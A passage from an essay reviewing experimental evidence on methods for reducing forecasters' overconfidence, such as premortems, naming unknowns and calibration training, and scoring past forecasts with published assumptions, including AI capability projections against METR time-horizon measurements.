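The effect was small, however. Overconfidence in that group fell from 7.4 to 5.2 points, mostly because people gave more correct answers. The written reasons can hardly have caused that improvement, because people wrote them after choosing their answers. Average confidence dropped by only 0.9 points. Eleven of the 66 people in the group could not manage the exercise. They wrote only or mostly reasons *for* their answer, so the researchers excluded them.

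Surveying all the evidence before choosing therefore seems to help more than raising a single objection afterwards. This fits the advice to run a key assumptions check before the analysts have a draft to defend.

There is little replication evidence. In 2004, Lawrence Sanna and Norbert Schwarz reported that students made more realistic predictions about an upcoming exam after listing reasons they might do poorly. *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, a 2018 conference abstract by Munnich, Ortega and colleagues, reports a failed attempt to replicate this result. The failure is a reason for caution but does not refute the original finding, because the abstract does not give the number of students.

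Many entries in a register contain a range, and Ferretti, Guney and colleagues (2016) tested a similar exercise on ranges in *Testing best practices to reduce the overconfidence bias in multi-criteria decision analysis*. They asked 110 students in Turin to estimate quantities such as the area of Italy. Some students then had to consider whether they could explain how the truth might lie outside their range, and widen the range if they could. Others considered bets on the same possibilities. Neither exercise made much difference. The students changed only about a third of their estimates, and their 90% ranges missed the truth about half the time.

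Another of their questions did somewhat better. The students said which side of their middle estimate they would rather bet on, and moved the estimate if they had a preference. Among those who had given a middle estimate directly, 106 of these moves went towards the truth and 57 went away from it. The question takes almost no effort to ask, and it addresses the problem of estimates that are too high or too low. A forecaster whose median date for some AI capability is 2030 could ask herself whether she would rather bet on an earlier or a later date.

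### Naming what is unknown

People can weigh their evidence fairly and still be overconfident because they forget how much is missing. Walters, Fernbach and colleagues tested a remedy for this in *Known Unknowns*. They gave 254 participants general-knowledge questions with four possible answers. One group wrote down two reasons why an answer they had rejected might be right. Another group wrote down two things they did not know that would help them decide. For example, someone asked which of four cars has the largest engine might not know whether one of the models is a saloon or an SUV.

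| | No exercise | Reasons for another answer | Two unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 61.1% | 61.4% | 56.8% |
| Correct answers | 37.6% | 44.2% | 41.3% |
| Overconfidence | 23.5 points | 17.2 points | 15.5 points |

Naming unknowns lowered people's confidence. Arguing for another answer did not change their confidence but helped them find the right answer, presumably because it led some of them to correct a mistake. If that result is reliable, arguing for another answer is the better exercise for discrimination.

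Walters and colleagues ran another experiment with 250 people, who answered ten questions without an exercise and ten with one. This time, arguing for the other answer did not raise the share of correct answers and lowered confidence by only two points. Naming unknowns worked again, cutting confidence by five points and overconfidence from 5.5 points to 0.8. Walters and colleagues also overstate the earlier evidence. They write that correct answers in the 1980 experiment rose to 69.7%, but that figure is the average confidence.

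Naming unknowns cut overconfidence from 15.3 points to 6.8 on topics where participants were normally overconfident, and had almost no effect on topics where they were well calibrated or underconfident. This is the most attractive finding because an exercise that works this way would be safe to recommend without first finding out whether a forecaster is overconfident or underconfident. But the difference in effect between the two kinds of topic narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and all these experiments come from one team.

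The exercise also requires some expertise. In an example from Walters and colleagues, an analyst judging whether Iraq has nuclear weapons may not have considered whether it has enriched uranium. Asking her what she doesn't know will probably make her think of it, provided she has heard that such weapons need enriched uranium. Similarly, a forecaster must know that companies have been using more reinforcement learning before she can write that she doesn't know how much of the recent speed-up in METR's data came from it.

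### Imagining failure

In a premortem, people pretend that a plan has already failed and list reasons against it. *The premortem*, an online review of the evidence, traces the idea to a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen.

The researchers counted the reasons but did not judge their quality. When the psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem in 2007, he described the result as a 30% improvement in people's ability to identify reasons *correctly*. The experiment did not show this, because a longer list does not necessarily contain more real causes of failure.

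Later experiments gave more consistent results on confidence. In 2010, Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had 178 students assess a plan for a university lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or its cons alone. But when the students then suggested solutions, confidence also recovered most in the premortem group. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) compared imagining failure with imagining success and with an unrelated task. Among 53 students, those who imagined failure lost the most confidence in a university's plan for handling a security breach. In a further test with 43 students, working in groups rather than alone made no detectable difference.

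Nobody in these experiments carried out the plan, so there was no outcome to judge the students' confidence against. If the plan was good, the students who trusted it less were making a mistake.

Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2022), in *Problems with Premortems*, ran the largest tests, with 2,345 people online who predicted basketball play-offs, managed fantasy football teams, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure reduced confidence again, especially compared with imagining success. It also made people more likely to blame their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and it did not lead them to do more to improve their results.

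The shift in blame could easily happen with an AI projection. A forecaster asked to imagine that her 2030 forecast has failed may blame a war over Taiwan or a surprise law. She is less likely to write that she trusted too short a stretch of METR's record. A premortem on a forecast should therefore include a separate question about the forecaster's own mistakes.

One experiment did compare the imagined problems with real ones. Darrell Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into small teams and gave them 45 minutes to identify risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse and recommend changes to it. The scenario came from a real project that had run into serious problems nobody foresaw. According to *The premortem*, teams that held a premortem found more of those problems than teams that brainstormed, and an expert panel that did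 not know which method each team had used rated more of their risks as both creative and plausible. This is the best evidence that imagining failure helps people find real weaknesses, although it rests on a single historical case.

The premortem's benefit over other structured methods is less clear. Peabody (2017), in *Improving Planning*, compared it with asking people to imagine the worst case. In an experiment with 72 people, the two methods produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions. In another with 82 people, the premortem produced more reasons. Peabody also had 52 army cadets plan and carry out field exercises, and teams made fewer fouls after a premortem than after the standard military procedure.

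People may also find a weakness and do nothing about it. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams that held premortems early in a year-long project. The teams listed almost 18 reasons for failure on average. Many of these concerned games that were too complicated, but few teams simplified their game. A forecaster can likewise add a serious doubt to her register and leave her probability unchanged.

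### Spreading probability over outcomes

Forecasters often write down a probability for every possible outcome, as the minister did with her four cases for the pace of progress. Earlier research suggested that this reduces overconfidence. When people did this, the 90% ranges implied by their answers were wider and contained the truth more often than the ranges other people gave directly.

Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that the table itself produced this result. People may put a few per cent in every row just because the row is there, even if they think the outcome impossible. In ten preregistered studies, they asked everyone for a best guess, had some participants fill in a table, and then measured everyone's confidence in the best guess in the same way. Participants predicted the results of American football and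 basketball games, or how many other people in the survey preferred Christmas to Thanksgiving.

The table usually increased people's confidence, though Hu and Simmons had expected it to do the opposite. In the last two studies, which had 2,051 participants in total, filling in the table raised people's estimate of the chance that their guess was nearly right by about five percentage points. People were already overconfident. In one of the football studies, for example, participants gave themselves a 61% chance of coming within five points of a team's score, but did so 38% of the time.

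The increase in confidence came from assigning the probabilities. When people only marked which outcomes were possible, their confidence stayed about the same, and in one study it fell slightly. Most people who filled in the table put more than half of the probability on the three rows nearest their guess. Seeing how little was left for the other outcomes may have persuaded them that their guess was right.

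Asking for several guesses also tended to increase confidence. Considering alternatives can make people more confident in their first idea if the alternatives look weak. Someone reviewing an assumption about growth in computing power would do better to look for the strongest case that growth will slow than to list five ways it might.

A forecaster who publishes the whole table may still benefit from it. Hu and Simmons also found that the tables usually implied wider ranges, and a wider range contains the true value more often, whatever the reason for its width. The danger is greater for a forecaster who fills in the table privately and then announces a single date more confidently than before.

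Detailed scenarios can cause the opposite problem. In experiments Tetlock reported in 2005, experts worked through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. Each scenario made its outcome seem more likely, so the experts' probabilities added up to well over 100%. The effect was strongest among the more open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, because they found it easier to believe every scenario. Splitting a branch of the car fault trees in two had a similar effect, making its causes seem more important.

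A forecaster can therefore become too sure of her first guess when she works from bare rows of numbers, and too ready to believe the alternatives when she reads vivid stories. Checking that the probabilities add up to 100% only partly corrects the second error, because the most detailed scenario may still have too large a share after she scales them all down.

### Telling people how overconfident they are

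Direct training aims to improve people's probability estimates without having them examine their premises. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested a very short version on national security officials. Between 2015 and 2023, 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners took his surveys at four military education programmes. Each official estimated the probability that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as "NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined".

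Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true less than 60% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and most would have done better by answering 50% to everything. These were quick, intuitive answers, but the officials were even more overconfident on the smaller set of questions about future events.

Friedman showed 689 randomly chosen officials a short explanation before they began. They read that earlier participants had been overconfident and that almost all of those participants would have scored better with less certainty. The officials spent an average of two minutes on the explanation and scored 0.274, while 643 others who had not seen it scored 0.291.

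Nearly all of the gain came from lower confidence. Officials' answers were on average 23 percentage points away from 50% with the explanation and 28 without it, and Friedman attributes 91% of the improvement to this change. The formula from the start of this section gives a similar result. With *c* at 0.28, a score of 0.291 implies that the officials favoured the right side about 57% of the time. At the same share, lowering *c* to 0.23 gives an expected score of 0.272, close to what Friedman observed. (The calculation is rough because the officials' confidence varied between answers.) The officials probably did not get better at telling true statements from false ones, and their score of 0.274 is still worse than answering 50% every time.

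The same explanation would have made the underconfident Canadian analysts studied by Mandel and Barnes less accurate.

Another of Friedman's experiments is relevant to how an assumptions check is worded. He randomly gave officials one of two opposite versions of a question, such as whether ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram or Boko Haram more than ISIS. The average answers to the two versions should add up to about 100%, but over 280 questions they added up to 110%, so people tended to favour whichever statement they saw. The first question in a key assumptions check is how confident the group is that a premise is *correct*, which can lead to the same error. A reviewer could instead ask half the group for the chance that computing power keeps growing at its recent rate, and the other half for the chance that it does not. If the two averages add up to 120%, the group's confidence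 depends partly on the wording.

Longer training has a better record. Between 2011 and 2015, the Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of volunteers for forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies, where they answered questions such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. The project randomly assigned some volunteers to less than an hour of training. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that this training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with no training. Friedman's two-minute training improved scores by about 6%, but the participants started with much worse scores and were tested only in a survey immediately afterwards.

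Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, examined 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 of the project's volunteers. The volunteers were overconfident by only three percentage points on average. An hour of training halved their overconfidence over the following year, and training combined with teamwork reduced it to one point. Unlike Friedman's officials, the volunteers could look things up, revise their forecasts as news came in and see their scores.

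The training probably improved discrimination too. If every forecast is three percentage points too high, the excess adds only 0.03², or 0.0009, to the average Brier score. Halving that excess could not produce a 6% gain unless the errors at some confidence levels were much larger than the average. Besides warning against overconfidence and excessive caution, the training also taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before, to average several opinions, and to use statistical models where these fit.

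Some of the project's materials resembled an assumptions check. One list of five principles for forecasters, with the acronym QUEST, included exploring assumptions and considering several of them. But Chang and colleagues tested their main training module as a whole and left future research to find out which parts worked, so the gain of 6 to 11% is not evidence for checking assumptions in particular.

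Feedback without training may not be enough to correct overconfidence. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* describes surveys of 3,388 tournament chess players with an average of almost 19 years of tournament experience. They claimed to be 89 points better than their official ratings. A player 89 points stronger than her opponent should score about 62%, so they in effect expected to score that much against players as good as themselves. The surveys concern beliefs about one's own skill, not the probability of events, and improving players can be better than their ratings. Still, AI forecasters who publish their scores every year may not automatically learn from them.

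If an organisation has only one hour, there is better evidence for spending it on this kind of training than on a key assumptions check. But the training doesn't identify which premise of a particular projection is weak, so it is a poor substitute when the result depends mostly on a single assumption.

### Language models as forecasters

Language models can also make forecasts, and anyone can add an assumptions check to the prompt. In 2025, Philipp Schoenegger, Cameron Jones, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers published tests of 38 prompts on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of the prompts barely changed forecasting accuracy. Telling a model to consider base rates helped slightly, and telling it to reason in a Bayesian way made its forecasts worse. Those models are now far behind the best ones, and newer models reason at length without special instructions, so they may already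 do some of what a check would involve.

*Overconfidence in people and LLMs* (Moore, 2026) announced a direct comparison of people and language models. Both would spread probability over possible answers, and a spread narrower than the true one would count as overconfidence. If people put a few per cent on outcomes they consider impossible, as Hu and Simmons suspect, this measure will make them look less overconfident than they are. Language models may not do the same, which would complicate the comparison.

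A proper trial of the whole check would be much easier with models than with people. A researcher could give a model the same question with and without the check, in separate conversations so that neither answer influences the other. She would need questions whose answers became known only after the model's training data ends, and would have to keep the model from finding them online. She would also need many different questions, because a thousand runs on one question show how much the model's answers vary but count as only one test of whether it was right.

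### The evidence for each step

The experiments differ in how closely they resemble AI forecasting. The table lists trivia as far from it, because somebody already knows the answer. It lists project plans, sports results and mostly factual surveys as medium, and forecasts of world events as near. Even the tournaments ran for only about nine months at a time, but a register for 2030 has to cover several years.

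| Step | Best evidence | Strength | Distance from AI forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing reasons against a view | Koriat and colleagues: overconfidence fell from 9.1 to 2.8 points, but only slightly with a single reason | Mixed, with one failed replication of a similar exercise | Far |
| Explaining how a range could be wrong | Ferretti and colleagues: 90% ranges still missed about half the time | Weak evidence of a small benefit | Far |
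| Naming unknowns | Walters and colleagues: overconfidence fell in two experiments | Promising, but from one team | Far |
| Imagining failure | Gandhi and colleagues: lower confidence; the torpedo experiment: more real problems found | Good for lower confidence, limited for finding true weaknesses | Medium |
| Assigning a probability to every outcome | Hu and Simmons: confidence in the best guess usually rose | Strong evidence of a small harm | Medium |
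| Building detailed scenarios | Tetlock's two experiments: probabilities added up to more than 100% | Moderate evidence of harm | Near |
| Two-minute warning about overconfidence | Friedman: Brier score of 0.274 instead of 0.291 | Strong for an immediate effect, almost all from lower confidence | Medium |
| Training of up to an hour | Chang and colleagues: Brier scores 6 to 11% better | Strong, and repeated over four years | Near |

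## The record of forecasts that published their assumptions

Most of those experiments lasted minutes or months. Some government agencies have published long-range forecasts alongside tables of assumptions for decades, so anyone can compare them with what happened. AI forecasts have a much shorter record, but a few have already passed their target dates.

### Assumption drag

In his 1978 book *Forecasting*, the political scientist William Ascher compared decades of American forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology with the outcomes. He concluded that a forecaster's core assumptions about the conditions in which a trend will develop mattered more for accuracy than the forecaster's method. A simple method was usually good enough when the core assumptions held, but no method could make up for wrong ones.

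Ascher called the continued use of outdated assumptions "assumption drag". American demographers, for example, kept assuming low birth rates after the baby boom had begun. Outdated assumptions persist partly because forecasters often borrow them from specialists in another field and don't notice when the specialists change their minds. Large models also take time to rebuild. The hardest cause to deal with is that a few years of contrary data may reflect a temporary change, so forecasters who wait to update their assumptions are sometimes right.

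AI projections also show signs of drag. The OECD paper by Hobbs and colleagues, published in February 2026 with evidence up to October 2025, used a doubling time of seven months for software tasks. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt had already put that year's doubling time at about 135 days, or four and a half months. The faster trend rested on few models, which was a reason to wait before adopting it. But readers of the OECD's projection could not see that there had been two rates to choose between.

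### Social Security

Konstantin Kashin, Gary King and Samir Soneji scored the US Social Security projections in two papers in 2015. The forecasts were roughly unbiased until about 2000. After that the errors grew, and most of them made the pension funds look healthier than they were. The ranges between the low-cost and high-cost assumptions also became less reliable. The trustees attach no probability to these ranges, so nobody can say exactly how often outcomes should fall outside them. But they call such extreme costs unlikely, so a range is too narrow if outcomes regularly fall outside it.

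Kashin and his colleagues interviewed people involved in the forecasts to find out what had gone wrong. They concluded that the actuaries, under pressure from politicians who wanted to change the programme, had held so firmly to their usual approach that they missed important changes in the data, such as retirees living longer than expected. If they are right, this was a case of assumption drag caused by a well-intentioned effort to resist political pressure.

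The actuaries disputed the criticism. The best point in their favour is the recession that began at the end of 2007, which few forecasters foresaw and which cut payroll tax income for years. Every projection from 2001 to 2007 missed it, so a tally of wrong forecasts counts the same recession many times. The recession does not explain errors about how long people live, but American life expectancy hardly rose between 2010 and 2019, which counts somewhat in the actuaries' favour.

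Fertility is a clearer case of drag. The US birth rate fell below 1.9 children per woman in 2011 and was about 1.6 by 2023, but the trustees' 2023 report still assumed a long-run rate of 2.0. They lowered it to 1.9 in 2024 and to 1.75 in 2026. When women postpone having children, the rate can fall for a while even if they eventually have just as many, so it was reasonable at first to expect some recovery, but less so with each year that passed without one. The trustees published the assumption every year, so anyone could see the gap, but it still lasted more than a decade.

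Publishing the assumptions made it possible to find out where the errors came from. In 1983, after a major reform, the Social Security trustees projected a surplus of 0.02% of payroll over the next 75 years. The 2026 report projects a shortfall of 4.42%. The agency's breakdown of each annual change shows that part of this deterioration is not forecasting error. It comes from moving the 75-year window forward, which replaces cheap early years with expensive later ones that the trustees had never forecast would be cheap.

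### Energy outlooks

The US Energy Information Administration publishes an annual outlook with its assumptions about economic growth, prices and technology. It also compares its old projections with the outcomes, which few AI forecasters do.

In 2005, Brian O'Neill and Mausami Desai used this record to examine the agency's projections from 1982 to 2000. Its projections of total energy consumption 10 to 13 years ahead were wrong by only about 4% on average. That sounds excellent, but energy consumption is economic output multiplied by the energy used per unit of output, and the agency had both parts wrong. At ten years or more, its figures for output were too high by over 15% and its figures for energy per unit were too low by over 15%. If one is 15% too high and the other 17% too low, the result is

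$$1.15 \times 0.83 \approx 0.95,$$

or only 5% too low. An outsider who scored the headline alone would have praised a forecast that was right mostly by luck. An AI forecast could go the same way if, for example, computing power grew more slowly than assumed and algorithms improved faster.

O'Neill and Desai found no improvement in the projections over the period. The agency published its assumptions throughout, but this was evidently not enough to correct two large and persistent errors.

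Some of its other errors came from a ground rule. The main projection generally assumes that current laws stay as they are, including the expiry dates of tax credits. Congress has repeatedly extended credits for wind and solar power, which is one reason the outlooks projected too little of both. The agency can fairly say that it never predicted the credits would end, but many readers treat the main projection as a forecast even though the report states the rule. Critics also argue that the agency was slow to recognise how quickly solar panels were getting cheaper, which the rule does not excuse.

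The outlooks include alternative cases, such as high and low economic growth, that readers can easily mistake for a range of likely outcomes. Lynn Kaack, Jay Apt, Granger Morgan and Patrick McSharry tested a replacement in 2017. They took the errors in the agency's past projections and used their spread to put a range around each new one. Suppose that five years after publication the natural logarithm of the ratio between actual and projected gas prices has typically varied with a standard deviation of 0.4. If such errors are centred on zero and follow a bell curve, an 80% range runs from the projection divided by 1.67 to the projection multiplied by 1.67, because

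$$e^{1.28 \times 0.4} \approx 1.67.$$

A projected price of $4 would then have a range of $2.40 to $6.70. Kaack and colleagues found that ranges built from past errors predicted outcomes better than the agency's own alternative cases. They published such ranges for 18 quantities in the 2016 outlook.

Forecasters can base a range on past errors without listing any assumptions, which is the most useful practical result in either record. Past errors include the effects of premises that nobody wrote down. In the mid-2000s, for instance, the outlooks showed the United States importing more and more liquefied natural gas, but shale drilling made the country a net exporter of gas by 2017. A range based on old errors would not have predicted shale, but it would have allowed for surprises as large as those the industry tends to produce.

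AI forecasters can't yet use the method for 2030. METR introduced the time horizon measure in March 2025, so no four-year forecast of it has reached its target date. Forecasters can start by measuring errors at six months and one year, if they keep their old forecasts.

### The OECD's ceiling

The OECD's scenarios can already be tested. In the "progress stalls" scenario, Hobbs and colleagues cap the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 50% success at double GPT-5's original 137 minutes, which is 274 minutes, or just over four and a half hours.

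On the tasks that METR revised in January, GPT-5's horizon is 214 minutes, so the ceiling becomes 428 minutes, or just over seven hours. The table compares each measurement with the ceiling on the same tasks.

| Model and tasks | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, original tasks | 289 minutes | 110 to 1,268 | 274 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5, revised tasks | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 | 428 minutes |
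| Claude Opus 4.6, revised tasks | 719 minutes | About 320 to 3,960 | 428 minutes |

METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its public record on 19 December 2025, so the best estimate for the model had passed the OECD's ceiling before the OECD published that ceiling. The estimate was only 15 minutes above the ceiling, and its interval was very wide. On the revised tasks, the estimate for the same model fell below the ceiling.

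Claude Opus 4.6, measured in February 2026, is stronger evidence. Its horizon of 12 hours was well above the ceiling of about seven, though the interval still reached below the ceiling. On METR's private tasks alone, its horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes, only three minutes above the ceiling. Using only those tasks might also move GPT-5's horizon, and so the ceiling, by 5 to 10%. On the February evidence, the assumption had probably failed. By November the reported horizon was about 40 hours, more than five times the ceiling, which left little doubt that it had failed.

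The other three scenarios also look too slow so far. Starting from 214 minutes in August 2025, the OECD's rules give about 14 hours for November 2026 if progress slows, 17 hours if it continues and 19 hours if it accelerates. The reported 40 hours is about twice the highest of these. The November figure is uncertain, though. If it were too high by a factor of 2.3, the largest systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered, the true value would be about 17 hours, which matches the scenario in which progress continues.

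Progress could still stall in 2027, at a much higher level than the OECD assumed, and a new edition could include that scenario. The entry for the old ceiling should then stay in the register, marked as failed in 2026. Otherwise, successive editions could keep raising the ceiling without ever recording that a stall the OECD considered plausible had not happened.

### The UK scenarios of 2023

The UK scenarios are harder to test. More than 70 experts took part in the original exercise in 2023. The team began with five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. According to the Government Office for Science, the team removed combinations whose outcomes made no sense together, and the experts then voted for the five most diverse and informative of the remaining 13. The experts chose scenarios for their usefulness, so their votes do not show which ones they expected.

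In one of the five, "AI Disappoints", the leading systems of 2030 were only just moving beyond the generative AI of 2023. The Government Office for Science wrote in June 2026 that AI systems already worked with high autonomy and surpassed experts in certain domains, so this premise had failed four years before 2030. In the slowest trajectory of the 2026 edition, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks, so the bottom of the range has moved up considerably in three years.

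The office judged that its 2023 uncertainties had held up well and kept them broadly the same. It moved limits on computing power and data into the uncertainty about capability, renamed several headings and rewrote all the evidence. A review of the premises inside each scenario would be more useful to policymakers, because premises can turn out to be false, whereas an uncertainty such as "how rapidly will AI improve?" is only a question. A department that had tested its plans against "AI Disappoints", for example, would want to know that it should stop using that scenario.

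### Scored forecasts of AI

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 80 specialists and 89 superforecasters estimated risks to humanity and many shorter-term developments. They argued in teams and wrote down their reasons. One question was whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. The superforecasters put the probability at 2.3% and the specialists at 8.6%. An AI system reached that standard in July 2025, giving the two groups Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1.

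The tournament had three other questions about AI tests, and progress beat expectations on those too. Across all four, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%. The questions were not independent, since all of them depended on how fast language models improved. The superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about three in 100,000 of all four results if the questions were independent, but as much as 2.3% if the outcomes were as closely linked as possible. The results are therefore better evidence of one mistaken premise about the pace of AI than of four separate mistakes.

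In a later study by the institute, most biosecurity experts and superforecasters expected that AI would not match a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until 2030 or later. When researchers ran the test, they found that a model available in spring 2025 already did, so these forecasters had misjudged what AI could already do. An assumption register with a field for the latest measurement would at least have shown that they didn't have one.

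The forecasters who expected very rapid progress have a mixed record. AI 2027 predicted that AI systems would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, by August 2025. A commenter under tdo's post noted that the best score that month was about 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario came out in April. Scores had risen roughly half as far as predicted. The AI Futures Project reviewed all its measurable predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

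| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% for Olympiad gold by the end of 2025 | Gold in July 2025 | Too slow |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | 85% on the coding test by August 2025 | About 75% | Too fast |
| Arguments ryan_greenblatt took seriously, 2025 | Eight-hour horizon by August 2025 | A little over two hours | Too fast |
| Cotra, January 2026 | Median of 24 hours at the end of 2026 | About 40 hours in November | Too slow |
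| Cotra, March 2026 | Over 100 hours at the end of 2026 | About 40 hours in November | Probably too fast |

The last two rows are forecasts Cotra made within two months of each other. In March, she noted that Claude Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, and raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours. At the current pace, the November level of 40 hours would grow to only about 52 hours by the end of the year. Her first forecast was too low by a factor of about two, and her second looks too high by about the same factor. The comparison is rough because she had doubted that METR would be able to measure such long horizons, and the new tasks may differ from those she had in mind. It still illustrates the risk of overcorrecting after an error.

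She had stated her reasoning in January, so readers can see where the first forecast went wrong. Her starting level of about five hours still looks right. Growth from five hours to 40 took about a year, or about four months for each of the three doublings. Almost all of the error was therefore in the pace, the one premise she had said she was unsure of.

ryan_greenblatt's review from August 2025 is more revealing, because the arguments he had taken seriously seem to have failed even though some of their premises held. They relied on companies greatly increasing reinforcement learning and getting much larger training runs to work. He judged that both had happened, including a run for GPT-5 much bigger than the one for GPT-4, but without any very large jump in ability. On his account, the inputs arrived and the expected pay-off from them did not.

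Hobbs and colleagues are less sure about the inputs. They note that OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of output from GPT-5, the same as for GPT-4o, while the large GPT-4.5 had cost $150. That may mean GPT-5 was not much bigger than its predecessors, although prices are poor evidence of how much computing power went into training. If so, the premise that failed was that training runs would grow, and the link between size and ability remains untested. Listing a premise helps a later reviewer only if someone can check whether it held, and AI companies often keep the relevant numbers secret.

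AI 2027 has erred in both directions. Naam finds that the scenario implies task lengths about three times those he estimates from benchmarks for the same models, which puts it five or six months ahead of events on that measure. But Mowshowitz interprets METR's assessment of Anthropic to mean that the acceleration of AI research is several months ahead of the scenario. If both comparisons are right, AI began to speed up research before it could complete tasks as long as the scenario assumed. That assumption was in the published model, so its makers could correct it, and Kokotajlo reduced the task length he thought an automated coder would need.

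### Separating the register from everything else

These records include good and bad forecasts with published assumptions, but they do not show whether publishing the assumptions improved the forecasts. Nobody knows how accurate the Social Security actuaries would have been if they had not published their assumptions. They might have done worse, because outsiders could not have criticised the assumptions, or better, because they would have had no published figures to defend.

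Comparing fields does not help much either in judging whether publishing assumptions improves accuracy. Agencies tend to publish assumptions when the stakes are high and the forecasts run for decades, and such forecasts would be less accurate than forecasts of next year's school enrolments whether or not their assumptions were published. People who state their premises may also be more careful in other ways. Scoring adds another bias, because forecasts that give a number and a reason are easier to prove wrong than vague ones, which seldom appear in tables of errors.

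Even a long record of forecasts may lack a comparison group. A quarterly survey of American economic forecasters, begun in 1968, asked for their key assumptions and methods as well as their probabilities for growth and inflation. That is close to an assumption register, but the survey asked every forecaster for these details, so there was no group without the request.

The Forecasting Research Institute has a panel of several hundred people who repeatedly answer questions about AI. The institute could use it to run the trial that assumption checks still lack, in which a randomly chosen half would fill in a short assumption register before forecasting. In 2022, four questions about AI tests depended largely on one premise, so a hundred questions about the pace of AI might provide little more evidence than a handful. The trial would also need questions on which AI progress could fall short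 of expectations. Otherwise, a register that only made people expect faster progress would appear to make them better forecasters.
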